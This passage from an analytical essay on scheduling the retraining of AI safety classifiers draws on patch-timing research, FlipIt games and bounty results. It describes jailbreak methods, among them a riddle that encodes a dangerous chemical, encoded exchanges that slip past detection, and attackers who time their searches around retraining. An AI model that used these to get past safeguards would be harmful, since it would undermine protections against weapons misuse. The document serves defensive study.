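That retraining eliminated all but about 5% of the successful attacks. If every retraining removed 95% of the accumulated loss, the formula above would give a best interval only 5% shorter and a cost 5% higher, and a planner could ignore imperfect repair.

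The later attackers, however, were working against the original system, so they had no reason to abandon strategies that the retrained classifier would block. Many of their prompts were probably also variations on ideas from the earlier ones, since both sets came from the same project. The result shows that retraining can restore a classifier's performance against known strategies and similar ones, but it gives much less information about the attacks people would write next. Piet and colleagues' detector still missed most attacks of two unfamiliar kinds after repeated retraining.

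Anthropic also found that retraining had raised the classifier's false positive rate on GPQA-bio, a collection of difficult biology questions, from 17.9% to 21.5%. A biologist who asked 1,000 such questions would have 36 more of them blocked. Anthropic thought that adding more harmless examples of advanced biology to the training data would probably solve the problem. Until someone adds them, the classifier is better at one part of its job and worse at another, and whether it has been "restored" depends on how much each kind of error matters.

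Retraining can also leave a classifier better than new. Before the May 2025 launch, Anthropic tested its release candidate on attacks that had succeeded in the bounty programme for an early version. The candidate blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for a previous system that had withstood thousands of hours of attack. By 2026 the company had noticed that many of the jailbreaks it found exploited overlapping weaknesses, so a fix for one jailbreak might block others that nobody had discovered. Equipment differs in this respect, because a new bearing does not strengthen the pump's other parts. The third assumption allows for such improvements as long as their size is predictable, but here the size depends on which attacks are related.

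### Flaws that retraining cannot reach

Retraining a classifier on the same inputs cannot remove weaknesses that come from information it doesn't receive. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for prompts and another for answers, and the answer classifier did not receive the prompt. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, an attacker asks about hydrochloric acid in a riddle that calls it "winter's breath", and the model answers in the same code, mentioning only sunlight, the sea and a cold vapour. A retrained answer classifier could block this answer only by also blocking a good deal of harmless writing about the weather.

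Cunningham and colleagues fixed this by having one classifier read the answer together with the prompt. This exchange classifier needed no special training, because they took the kind of classifier they had already trained on prompts and had it follow the conversation as the model wrote. They then hired people to attack the old and new systems. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

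| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Computing cost (old system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 28 |
| Production system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

Testers found two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, less than half the old system's rate. That difference could be due to chance, since at the old rate they would have found two or fewer about one time in five. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If all four systems were equally robust, a difference this large between the newer systems' combined rate and the old system's would arise by chance only about one time in twenty.

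The redesign may not explain the whole improvement. The exchange classifier used a larger model to read answers than the old system did, and the tests of the later systems used different questions and payments. Expert testers outside the bounty programme still found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools, although no single attack within the programme got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from it.

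Government testers prompted another redesign when they found a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges to evade Anthropic's usual detection methods. Anthropic could have trained its classifiers to recognise that encoding, but it restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks.

The table also shows why a company might postpone repairs to an old design. The production system needs less than 4% of the old system's computing and refuses less real traffic, 0.05% compared with 0.073%. Retraining the old system shortly before it was replaced would have improved protection for only a few weeks. A company that waits is like the machine owner described earlier, who expects a better model soon but risks it arriving late.

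### When an update makes things worse

Software companies have long experience with repairs that cause new problems. Beattie and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, asked when system administrators should install security patches. Installing a patch on the first day may crash the system, because new patches sometimes contain faults, but waiting too long gives attackers time to use the weakness that the patch would have closed. Over time, the risk from the patch falls and the risk of a break-in rises. After studying past patches, Beattie and colleagues concluded that ten days and thirty days after release were good times to install one.

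Waiting to install a patch helps the administrator because other people install it first and report its faults. Anthropic is the only user of its own classifiers, so holding a new version back for ten days does not get it tested. The company has to test it itself, for example with a shadow deployment, in which the new classifier scores real conversations without blocking any. Cunningham and colleagues ran one for a month. A shadow deployment measures how much traffic the new version would refuse, but not how many attacks it would miss.

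Anthropic generally runs a dedicated bounty to look for attacks the classifier misses before it installs a significant change. But the bounty may not reveal that an update has weakened the classifier. Testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability. At that rate, a 500-hour bounty would find nothing about 75% of the time, and 56% of the time if an update had doubled the number of vulnerabilities. A thorough bounty also raises the cost of each update, which makes it best to update less often.

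Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, present a method for scheduling updates when a new version may be worse than the one it replaces. They call such an update unsafe. The owner sets a limit on the expected number of unsafe updates over the whole period. The method uses records of how earlier models improved with more data to estimate the value of each future version and the chance that it will be worse than any version before it. It then searches all possible schedules for the most valuable one that stays within the limit.

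The risk in a single update depends on how clearly models improve. In the theoretical part of the paper, the expected improvement grows in proportion to the waiting time h, but the random variation grows only with its square root. The chance that an update is unsafe is therefore

Φ(−μ√h / σ),

where μ is the average improvement per period, σ measures the noise, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. Suppose a month of new data improves a classifier by one point on average, with a standard deviation of two points.

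| Time between updates | Chance that an update is unsafe | Expected unsafe updates in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 31% | 11.1 |
| 4 months | 16% | 1.4 |
| 9 months | 7% | 0.3 |

Waiting longer between updates reduces their number and makes each one safer. When the period is long, doubling the noise makes the best interval about four times as long. Greater caution lengthens the interval much less, since each tenfold cut in the budget for unsafe updates adds roughly the same amount of time.

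Spacing updates evenly loses some of their benefit. In a simulation where models improved clearly, and with a budget of 0.01 unsafe updates, Zhou and colleagues' schedule obtained 82% of the gain from updating every period, compared with 53% for the best evenly spaced schedule. Most of the updates in their schedule came in the first half of the simulation, when the models were learning fastest.

The model leaves out the main reason for retraining a safety classifier, which is that its performance can fall as attackers find new bypasses. Zhou and colleagues assume that the population stays the same and that the choice of version does not affect the data used to train later ones. An old version therefore never gets worse, and its owner loses only the improvement a newer one would have brought. If attackers are finding more bypasses every month, the gap between old and new versions grows faster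 than the table shows, which makes updates safer and delays more harmful. The method also counts unsafe updates without measuring how bad they are, so a version that misses one more attack in a million counts the same as one that stops working.

Waiting is therefore easiest to defend when the gain from an update is small and uncertain, as with a routine retraining after a quiet month. When there is a serious bypass that anybody can copy, a classifier that blocks it 99% of the time is almost certainly better than one that lets it through, even if the new version has some unknown faults. A company can also restore the old version if the new one works badly, though it would probably notice an excess of false positives much sooner than a rise in missed attacks.

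The harm from a bypass occasionally shrinks without any repair. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

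## Whether a missed attack can be priced

The harm from a missed attack is the least certain figure in a retraining calculation. Earlier examples used an invented price of $100 for each missed attack. Changing that price to $10 made the best retraining interval 8.2 months, and changing it to $1,000 made it 25 days. The fourth assumption is that a company can replace the invented price with a real one, measured on the same scale as the cost of retraining.

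### What goes on each side

| Entry | Counts against | Where a company can find the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for training | Retraining | Its own accounts |
| Labelling new examples | Retraining | Staff hours and contractors' rates |
| Evaluation, including bounties | Retraining | Staff hours and awards |
| Extra harmless requests that the new version refuses | Retraining | A trial on real traffic, times a price per refusal |
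| Extra attacks that the old version misses | Keeping the old version | An estimate of the misses, times a price per miss |

Running a classifier also costs money, but most of that expense doesn't affect when to retrain. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version added 23.7% to computing and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries, while its successor adds about 1% and refuses 0.05%. Suppose a company spends $10 million a month running its main model and receives 100 million harmless queries. The newer design would cut the classifier's computing bill from $2.37 million to about $100,000 a month, and wrongful refusals from 380,000 to 50,000. These savings are a good reason to change the design, but the company pays the classifier's running costs whether it retrains this month or next, so they matter to the timing only if retraining changes them.

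Retraining sometimes changes them. If a new version refused 0.01% more of those queries, it would refuse 10,000 more requests each month. At $2 per refusal, that would cost an extra $20,000 a month, as much as the earlier examples assumed for the retraining itself. Evaluation can be expensive too. A single top bounty of $45,000 is more than twice that amount.

When a classifier blocks a harmless request, most people lose a few minutes, but a few may lose much more. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Questions about such work can look like questions about poisons, and a refusal that delayed a drug like this would cost far more than $2. Exemptions reduce the problem, and by February 2026 Anthropic had agreed to let one large life sciences company use its models without these classifiers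 for up to 10,000 people.

### Scams and other frequent harms

The price of a missed attack should include only the harm that the AI system adds. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) calls this "uplift", the difference between the harm people do with AI and the harm they would have done without it.

For frequent, modest harms, a company can estimate from records how much loss a missed attack adds. Suppose investigators trace 100,000 scam messages that got past a classifier and find 200 victims who lost $1,500 each. The average loss is $3 per message. If the scammers would have stolen two-thirds of the money with other tools, the price of a miss is $1.

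The two-thirds is the least reliable figure, because nobody can observe what the scammers would have done otherwise. But under the square-root rule, a company that uses $1 will pay at most 6% more than the minimum if the true price is between 50 cents and $2. The assumption holds well enough for harms like these.

A company can price such harms separately if it uses separate classifiers for them. For example, Anthropic excludes fraud and scams from the scope of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, and it has other classifiers for some of the excluded topics.

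### When a rare catastrophe sets the price

Anthropic's classifiers against biological and chemical weapons guard against a different kind of loss. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic wrote that nobody could yet reliably estimate the probability of a catastrophe involving these weapons or the damage to expect from one.

The size of the damage is easier to estimate than its probability. Anthropic cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, including harm to health, with a range of $10 trillion to $22 trillion. The top of that range is only about twice the bottom, but nobody knows the chance that a missed attack leads to such an event.

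Suppose each miss does $100 of ordinary harm and has a tiny chance of leading to a $16 trillion catastrophe. The table uses the earlier example, in which each retraining costs $20,000 and each month of ageing adds 59 misses to the monthly total.

| Chance that a miss leads to catastrophe | Average price of a miss | Best retraining interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | 2.6 months |
| 1 in 1 trillion | $116 | 2.4 months |
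| 1 in 10 billion | $1,700 | 19 days |
| 1 in 100 million | $160,100 | 2 days |

A company that investigated a million missed attacks would almost certainly find an average loss of $100 in all four cases. In the last case, more than 99.9% of the true average comes from an event missing from the company's records. A rule that minimises average cost would therefore set the retraining interval almost entirely from a number the company cannot measure.

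One way to estimate the chance of a rare event is to multiply the chances of the steps that lead to it. Thezvi describes how Anthropic did this in August 2026 for weapons more dangerous than any known pathogen. It put the chance that a given well-resourced group attempts to make one at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses or accidentally releases the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. The product is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Ten such groups would bring the total to between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which is the range thezvi reports. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, and thezvi thinks even the top is too low. A company would still have to work out how much of that risk comes from attacks its classifier misses.

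A company could instead count only its own losses from lawsuits, lost customers or a government order to withdraw a model. That makes the price of a missed attack finite, since a company can't lose more than it is worth, but leaves out most of the harm to everyone else.

Missed attacks would not each have a fixed price even if the chance of catastrophe were known. Anthropic expects that a person without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. If so, one answer might help an attacker very little, while a hundred answers to related questions could help a great deal. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might instead get a detailed plan quickly and carry it out without further help.

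### How much the square root helps

A defender of the cost comparison can reply that the price doesn't need to be accurate. The best retraining interval varies only with the square root of the price, so a price four times too high or too low raises the total cost by 25%. Regol and colleagues also found that their method tolerated wrong cost ratios on the one dataset where they tested this.

This is a good reply for scams. For catastrophic misuse, the error in the price could be far larger than a factor of four.

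| Error in the price of a miss | Total cost compared with the minimum |
|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.25 times |
| 100 times | 5 times |
| 10,000 times | 50 times |
| 1 million times | 500 times |

Regol and colleagues' experiments do not cover this case because they give every mistake the same cost. Their main tests used ten cost ratios, from zero up to the point where retraining stops being worthwhile.

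Guessing the price of a missed attack too low also costs more than guessing it too high. Suppose a company uses $100 when the true price is $160,100. It retrains every 2.6 months and pays about $11.7 million a month more than necessary. If it makes the opposite mistake, it retrains every two days and wastes about $290,000 a month. This favours a high price when in doubt, but doesn't determine how high. At $16 million a miss, the rule would require retraining every five hours, but deploying a new version can take days.

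### Limits in place of prices

Maintenance engineers use another method for parts whose failure could kill people. They set a limit on the risk, then look for the cheapest way to stay within it.

Some rotating parts of a jet engine, such as turbine disks, are life-limited because a disk that bursts can throw fragments through the engine's casing and into the aircraft. The manufacturer uses tests and fatigue calculations to set a maximum number of flights at which the chance of a dangerous crack is still very small. Once regulators approve that limit, airlines must remove the disk before exceeding it, even if it looks sound.

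Cost still matters below the limit. Suppose a disk may make 20,000 flights and has made 17,000 when its engine comes in for an overhaul, with the next overhaul due after another 4,000. The airline can replace the disk now and waste 15% of its life, or keep it and bring the next overhaul forward by 1,000 flights. If a disk costs $400,000, replacing it now wastes $60,000. The airline should replace it now if the earlier overhaul would cost more than that, and it can make this comparison without putting a price on a crash.

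Limiting the chance of failure can cost much more than the cheapest policy. In the first replacement example, the cheapest policy was to replace machines at 6.1 months, and 23% of them failed before then. To keep that share to 1%, the owner would have to replace each machine after 1.2 months, at about two and a half times the minimum cost.

Someone weighing costs would choose 1.2 months only if a failure cost about 100 times as much as a planned replacement, rather than five times as in that example. Any limit implies a price, so setting one still requires a judgement about how much safety is worth. But other people can check whether a company has kept to a limit, while nobody can check a price that depends on an event that has never happened.

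Anthropic took a similar approach in 2025 but set no numerical limit. It aimed to identify the most likely ways AI could help people get and use these weapons, and to put significant obstacles in their way. It rejected both a requirement that the safeguards be 100% effective and measures whose costs were out of proportion to their benefits.

### One day in five to ten

The same 2025 report contains a figure that could serve as a limit. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less". This was a forecast, not a promise, but the company said it would consider costly remedies if such jailbreaks were available far more often.

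Let D be the average time from the publication of such a jailbreak to its repair, and U the average gap between that repair and the next publication. Over many cycles, the share of time during which a jailbreak is available, or the exposure, is

D / (U + D).

The gap must be at least four times the repair time to keep exposure at or below one day in five, and at least nine times the repair time to keep it at or below one day in ten.

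| Repair time | Gap needed for one day in five | Gap needed for one day in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4 days | 9 days |
| 5 days | 20 days | 45 days |
| 10 days | 40 days | 90 days |
| 6 weeks | 24 weeks | 54 weeks |

If jailbreaks appear at random, a second one may become public before the company has repaired the first. With a five-day repair, allowing for this raises the gaps needed only slightly, to about 22 and 47 days.

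The company can now minimise cost without pricing a catastrophe. Suppose repairs take five days, the gaps between them average 30 days, and exposure is limited to 10% of days. Exposure is 14%, which is over the limit. An on-call team that shortens repairs to three days would cut it to 9%, and so would a stronger classifier that lengthens the gaps to 50 days. If the team costs $40,000 a month and the classifier $90,000, the company should hire the team.

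The repair time has to include the time it takes to notice the problem. In April 2026, contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, but Mythos Preview had been reachable for roughly two weeks. D in the exposure formula is therefore about two weeks.

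Anthropic quoted the old forecast in its February 2026 risk report without giving a new number. It wrote that it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since May 2025 and concluded that highly effective public ones were "rare", though it had been slow to fix privately reported ones. According to thezvi, the August report added little about classifiers, which suggests that the estimate had not changed much.

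Nine months without a known public jailbreak is encouraging, but how encouraging depends on the repair time. Even if such jailbreaks appeared at random every 90 days on average, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in nine months. At that rate, exposure would be about 5% with five-day repairs, which is well within the forecast, but about a third with six-week repairs. Anthropic also acknowledged that its investigators may have failed to get into the private spaces where people share jailbreaks.

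The forecast covers only public jailbreaks, and a skilled team can find its own. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. An attacker with the same ability would have a working jailbreak most of the time, whether or not a public one was available.

The average also leaves out how long each jailbreak lasts. Exposure on one day in ten could mean 36 separate days in a year or a single stretch of five weeks. Someone who needs a month of continuous help would get much more out of the single stretch, so a company should limit its longest repair time as well as its average exposure.

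Exposure can also differ between groups of users. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it would treat any period when its output classifiers were down and harmful queries got answers as somewhat like having a universal jailbreak available, only worse. By that standard, exposure on the contractor platforms described earlier was 100% for eleven months, for about 50,000 people. ai.rud.is points out that only the vendors had vetted these people. If those platforms carried 1% of all traffic, they would add one percentage point to the company's average exposure. A separate limit for each platform would reveal gaps that the average hides.

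### Ranking jailbreaks by severity

An exposure limit applies equally to every jailbreak that meets its definition. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks could help a company decide which ones to fix first without putting a price on any of them.

Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four questions and adds up the results. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, and one that is already public gets the full score for how easily attackers can obtain it. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, Anthropic stops scoring and assigns it level 0.

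A company could set a repair deadline for each severity level. Suppose that halving the repair time doubles the cost of the repair, and that the harm grows by the same amount each day until the repair is done. The best repair time is then inversely proportional to the square root of the daily harm. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means four, each step up the scale should halve the deadline. A company that allows two days at level 4 would allow four days at level 3, eight at level 2 and sixteen at level 1.

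Only the top deadline then has to be set separately, and this can be done with a limit on exposure. If level 4 jailbreaks are repaired in two days, exposure stays within one day in ten as long as an average of at least 18 days passes between a repair and the next level 4 jailbreak.

CNAS proposes that the US government use a similar ranking to choose its response to a jailbreak, from patching it to restricting access to users with verified identities or withdrawing the model. One of the four CNAS criteria, depth, has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's scale. Depth distinguishes jailbreaks that work for a single exchange from those that last through a long conversation or an extended task. This distinction would matter a lot for biological weapons, because the attacker is likely to need help for weeks.

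Adding up scores can also give very different jailbreaks the same total. One that gives experts a severe new capability but scores zero on everything else gets a four, as does one that scores a single point on each question. Anthropic partly deals with this by letting staff raise a rating, for instance if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

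## When attackers react to the schedule

Exposure limits and repair deadlines help a company that cannot estimate the cost of a missed attack, but the company still has to estimate how often new jailbreaks appear. That rate may depend on what the company does. If attackers know that any bypass will stop working within a week, some may not bother to look for one. Others may time their attacks to follow each update. Both reactions violate the fifth assumption, that the schedule does not affect deterioration.

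### FlipIt

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this problem as a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. Each has a button, and pressing it gives that player control until the other player presses. A player can find out who has control only by pressing. Each player's score is the share of time they spend in control, minus a penalty for each press.

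For a classifier, the company takes control by retraining, and the attacker takes control by finding a new bypass. Van Dijk and colleagues measure the resources each move uses in days of control, so an attack that uses the equivalent of k days is worthwhile only if it wins the attacker more than k days of control.

Suppose the defender renews the resource every d days, and the attacker strikes at regular intervals of at least d days without knowing when the renewals fall. Each attack is equally likely to land at any point between two renewals, so it gives the attacker an average of d/2 days of control. Attacking is a net loss when d/2 is less than k, so the attacker gives up once the defender renews more often than every 2k days.

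A better-informed attacker is harder to discourage. In another version of the game, the attacker learns with each move exactly when the defender last moved, so a regular schedule is completely predictable. This attacker moves just after each renewal, keeps control for the full d days until the next one, and gives up only when d is below k. If k is ten days, renewing every 15 days would drive off the less-informed attacker, but the better-informed one would have control almost all the time.

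A small error in the interval can therefore greatly increase the defender's losses. Suppose each renewal sets the defender back the equivalent of two days of control. Renewing slightly more often than every ten days keeps the well-informed attacker away, and the defender loses 0.2 days of control per day. Renewing every 11 days slightly reduces the loss from renewals but brings the attacker back, and the total loss rises to 1.18 days per day. An interval 10% too long makes the loss almost six times as high. Under the square-root rule for the boiler, the same mistake adds less than half a percent.

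Deterring a well-informed attacker is worthwhile only if a renewal takes fewer resources than an attack. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore advise defenders to reduce the resources needed for renewal, for instance by running servers as virtual machines that staff can rebuild from a clean copy.

### Renewing at random times

If a regular schedule is easy to exploit, the obvious remedy is an irregular one. Van Dijk and colleagues studied a defender whose next renewal is equally likely at every moment. Its renewals have a constant hazard, like the failures of the fuse that blows when lightning strikes. Knowing the date of the last renewal then doesn't help the attacker predict the next one, and the attacker's best reply is to strike at regular intervals, as it would without knowing that date.

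Random times remove the attacker's timing advantage, but the defender still has to renew often. The attacker gives up only when the average interval is k or less, the same limit as for a regular schedule with a well-informed attacker. Randomness helps when the defender cannot renew that often. Such a defender would lose control almost completely on a regular schedule, but keeps it part of the time with random renewals because the attacker has to guess when to strike.

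Adding a fixed wait before each random one works better still. In simulations that deducted ten units of time from the attacker for each attack and five from the defender for each renewal, purely random renewals had to come every ten units on average to keep the attacker out. Adding a fixed wait of 12 units allowed the average interval to rise to about 18, which raised the defender's score from 0.50 to 0.72.

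That improvement depends on the attacker having to spend resources to find out who has control. An attacker who can see each renewal without spending any can attack immediately afterwards and keep control until the next one, however the defender chose the interval's length. No schedule with an average interval above k would then deter the attacker.

Random retraining dates still help against people who save up their attacks. With the monthly schedule described at the beginning, they gain by waiting until just after a retraining. If retraining is equally likely on any day, the expected time until the next one is always the same, so they gain nothing by waiting.

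This protection raises costs when there is also ordinary drift. If losses grow steadily, random intervals cause twice the staleness loss of regular intervals with the same average length, because the long intervals add disproportionately to the loss. Even if the company shortens the average interval to compensate, its total cost is 41% higher than with the best regular schedule.

### Where a classifier differs from the game

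Attackers can usually tell without extra effort that a bypass has stopped working, because the classifier blocks a prompt that used to get through. Van Dijk and colleagues describe the same problem with stolen passwords. A thief detects a reset by trying to log in, but the owner does not learn from the reset whether anyone had stolen the password.

Retraining may also fail to stop a bypass. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest a variant in which patching a machine doesn't remove an intruder who used an unpublished flaw, but reinstalling the software does. If each retraining has a 50% chance of stopping a given bypass, one found just after a retraining lasts two intervals on average. The company would then have to retrain twice as often to make attackers give up.

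In FlipIt, one player has full control at any time and the other has none, and *BG-FlipIn* (2025), an extension of the game, keeps that rule. But a classifier faces thousands of people at once, and one of them may have a working bypass while the classifier still stops everyone else. Attackers also value a bypass very differently. If finding a universal jailbreak costs $25,000, close to Anthropic's top bounty in 2025, k is 50 days for a scammer who can earn $500 a day with it, but half a day for a spy agency that values it at $50,000 a day. Someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum pays almost nothing, so no practical schedule would deter them.

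Frequent retraining is therefore most likely to discourage people who search for attacks themselves for a modest reward. As the company shortens the interval between retrainings, attackers drop out gradually, and those who stay include the ones with the most to gain.

FlipIt also assumes that attackers want to keep control, but some need it only once. If a single conversation gives them everything they want, retraining the next day is too late. The game fits better when an attacker needs help for weeks, as Anthropic expects a non-expert trying to make a weapon would.

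### Attackers who have to search

In the basic FlipIt game, an attacker who presses the button gets control immediately, but jailbreakers first have to find something that works. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (Zhang, Zheng and Shroff, 2015) extends the game so that each attack takes time, the attacker sees every renewal, the defender sees nothing, and a renewal stops any attack in progress. The paper proves that the attacker should then either start again immediately after a renewal or wait until the next one. If attacks always take the same time, renewing at intervals shorter than that gives the defender no extra protection.

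A stripped-down version, made up for this comparison, gives rough numbers for a classifier. Suppose the company retrains every T days, each retraining stops the old bypass, and attackers need S days to find another. They then have a working bypass for the last T − S days of each interval, so the exposed share of time is

(T − S) / T if T is longer than S, and zero otherwise.

| Retraining interval | Search takes 30 days | Search takes 7 days | Search takes 2 days |
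|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| 30 days | 0% | 77% | 93% |
| 90 days | 67% | 92% | 98% |

Weekly retraining gives complete protection against the slowest attackers and fairly little against the fastest. Exposure depends only on the ratio of search time S to retraining interval T. A company facing two-day searches could cut its exposure from 71% to 43% by retraining twice a week or, without doubling its retraining bill, by improving the classifier so that searches take four days.

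The zeros in the table are too optimistic, because searches do not all take the same time. If attackers are equally likely to succeed on any day and need 30 days on average, some will succeed within the first week, and weekly retraining leaves 11% exposure. If ten independent teams each still need 30 days on average but share their discoveries, the first success takes only three days on average, and exposure rises to 61%.

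Retraining may also stop the old bypass without interrupting the search for a new one. *Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD* (Jones, Outkin and colleagues, 2015) presents a game designed at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. The defender can "take" the resource back, which leaves any search in progress intact, or "morph" it, which also makes the attacker restart the search. In the search-time model, an attacker who needs exactly 30 days never succeeds if every weekly retraining is a morph. If every retraining is a take, the attacker finishes on day 30 and keeps the bypass until the next retraining on day 35, for an exposure of 14%.

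When searches survive retraining, attackers can also gain by timing them. Jones and colleagues give the example of an attack that takes exactly three-quarters of the defender's interval, or five and a quarter days with weekly retraining. An attacker who always starts immediately after a retraining has a working bypass for the last quarter of every week. An attacker who first waits a little over a quarter of a week finishes just after the next retraining and has the bypass for almost the whole second week. Exposure rises from 25% to 50%, and the attacker searches half as often. Jones and colleagues also proved that delay never helps when success is most likely early in a search and becomes steadily less likely later.

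### All or nothing

Search time also makes attackers easier to discourage. In the version where retraining stops searches, an attacker spends k on each bypass and gets T − S days of use from it, so the attacker gives up if T is less than S + k.

Suppose that attackers need two days to find a bypass, and that the search is worthwhile only if they can then use the bypass for at least five days. They therefore give up if the company retrains more often than weekly. The company pays $20,000 for each retraining and loses $5,000 on each day that attackers have a working bypass. These figures are invented, as in the earlier examples.

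| Retraining interval | Exposed share of time | Company's total cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 0% (attackers give up) | $3,333 |
| 8 days | 75% | $6,250 |
| 14 days | 86% | $5,714 |
| 30 days | 93% | $5,333 |
| Never | 100% | $5,000 |

The company has tried retraining every 8, 14 and 30 days, and in its records costs fall as the interval gets longer. A planner who fits a curve to these records without knowing about the threshold will advise the company to stop retraining. But the cheapest interval in the table is six days, shorter than any the company has tried.

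The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. A company that already retrains every six days sees no attacks, so its classifier doesn't seem to deteriorate. Replacement theory would then advise a longer interval, and the attackers would return. In both cases, the planner correctly measured the loss under the schedules the company used, but those measurements don't apply to the schedule the planner recommends.

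With these assumptions, the best policy is always either to retrain just often enough to make attackers give up or never to retrain. Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked for the cheapest way to drive attackers out of their game. As conditions changed, the best use of morphs could jump from none to as many as possible.

Cheaper retraining makes the records less misleading. At $2,000 per retraining, an 8-day interval costs $4,000 a day and a 30-day one costs $4,733, so the planner would at least try shorter intervals. In this example, shorter intervals cost less per day only when a retraining costs less than $10,000, the amount the company saves while attackers spend two days searching.

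The sharp jump occurs because every attacker in the example has the same costs and search time. With a mixture of attackers it would become a slope, perhaps a steep one. The threshold is also lower if searches survive retraining. Take an attacker who needs 30 days on average, is equally likely to succeed on any day, and spends the equivalent of 11 days of use on each attack. In Jones and colleagues' game, such an attacker's average gain in days of control is

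T / (1 − e^(−T/S)) − S.

The first term is the average time from the start of a search to the retraining that ends the bypass, and subtracting S leaves the time the attacker could use the bypass. The gain equals the cost of 11 days when T is about 20 days. To keep the gain from exceeding the cost, retraining would have to be about twice as frequent as under the S + k rule, which gives 41 days. If automation made the search ten times faster and cheaper, the limit on T would fall from 20 days to two.

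### How fast attackers can search

The best public evidence on search times comes from people whom companies or governments have asked to attack their systems. In an eight-day contest in February 2025, 339 people held over 300,000 conversations with a demonstration version of Anthropic's first classifiers. Four teams shared $55,000 for universal, near-universal or multiple jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. S was therefore at most about a week for the group as a whole, although most participants won nothing. If S is six hours, as it was for the UK AI Security Institute with GPT-5.5, even daily retraining would leave 75% exposure.

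In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it had automated such searches. It compared the automated system with bug bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11, using the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with "weeks to months of bounty time".

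If the search time S falls from 30 days to two, exposure under monthly retraining rises from zero to 93%. Anthropic probably retrained less often than monthly. If the three generations were each in service for a third of the bounty period, each lasted about 48 days. At that interval, exposure in the model is 38% with 30-day searches and 96% with two-day searches.

Those figures probably exaggerate how much automation has helped real attackers. "Weeks to months" is how long the bounties ran, and participants may have found their first working attack much sooner. Anthropic also has advantages that a typical attacker lacks. It can test its own classifiers as often as it likes without losing its account, and it has years of records of what worked. An outsider has to pay for access and avoid detection. But outsiders have capable models to help them, and a well-funded group could build a similar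 system.

Deterrence could become impractical if attackers search faster. In the earlier example, suppose automation lets attackers find an attack in half a day and recover its cost in another half a day. To make them give up, the company would have to retrain more than once a day, spending over $20,000 a day to avoid losing $5,000. Retraining that often would be worthwhile at $2,000 each time, but the company might not be able to do it, since even Sangfor's largely automated updates take most of a day.

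The company could also use the same automation to attack each new version for two days before installing it, and fix the weaknesses that are easiest to find. Outsiders with similar tools would then have to search for longer, which raises S without more frequent retraining.

### Whether frequent retraining teaches attackers

The analysis so far assumes that each search takes as long as the last, but attackers may get better with practice. In Jones and colleagues' game, an attacker who has succeeded once tends to succeed sooner the next time, until the defender makes a morph move, which removes what the attacker has learned. *Adaptive Learning Theory* (Vineyard, Parekh and colleagues, 2016), a Sandia poster, proposes using this game to decide when to retrain machine-learning models, but it includes no measurements.

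Attackers' ability to learn matters. Suppose their first search for a way past the classifier takes 30 days, and each later search is 10% shorter than the one before because they learn from being shut out and finding a new way in.

| Retraining | Exposure without learning | First year with learning | Second year with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 1% | 41% | 83% |
| Every two months | 51% | 62% | 80% |

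In the first year, monthly retraining still gives better protection. By the second year, attackers have had twice as much practice against the monthly schedule, and exposure is slightly higher than under the slower schedule, even though the company has paid for twice as many retrainings. The 10% figure is invented. If retraining made the attackers' experience useless, the figures in the first column would apply again.

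Changing a defence frequently can do harm even without this kind of learning. In *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, Anderson and Mitchell built two mathematical models of defences that keep changing and found that some settings made the protected system less secure than it would otherwise have been.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies a milder form of the same feedback, in which models change the data they later learn from. Each retraining fits the next model to the data that people produce while a company uses the current one. A model is "performatively stable" if it is already the best fit to the data it brings about, so that retraining would not change it.

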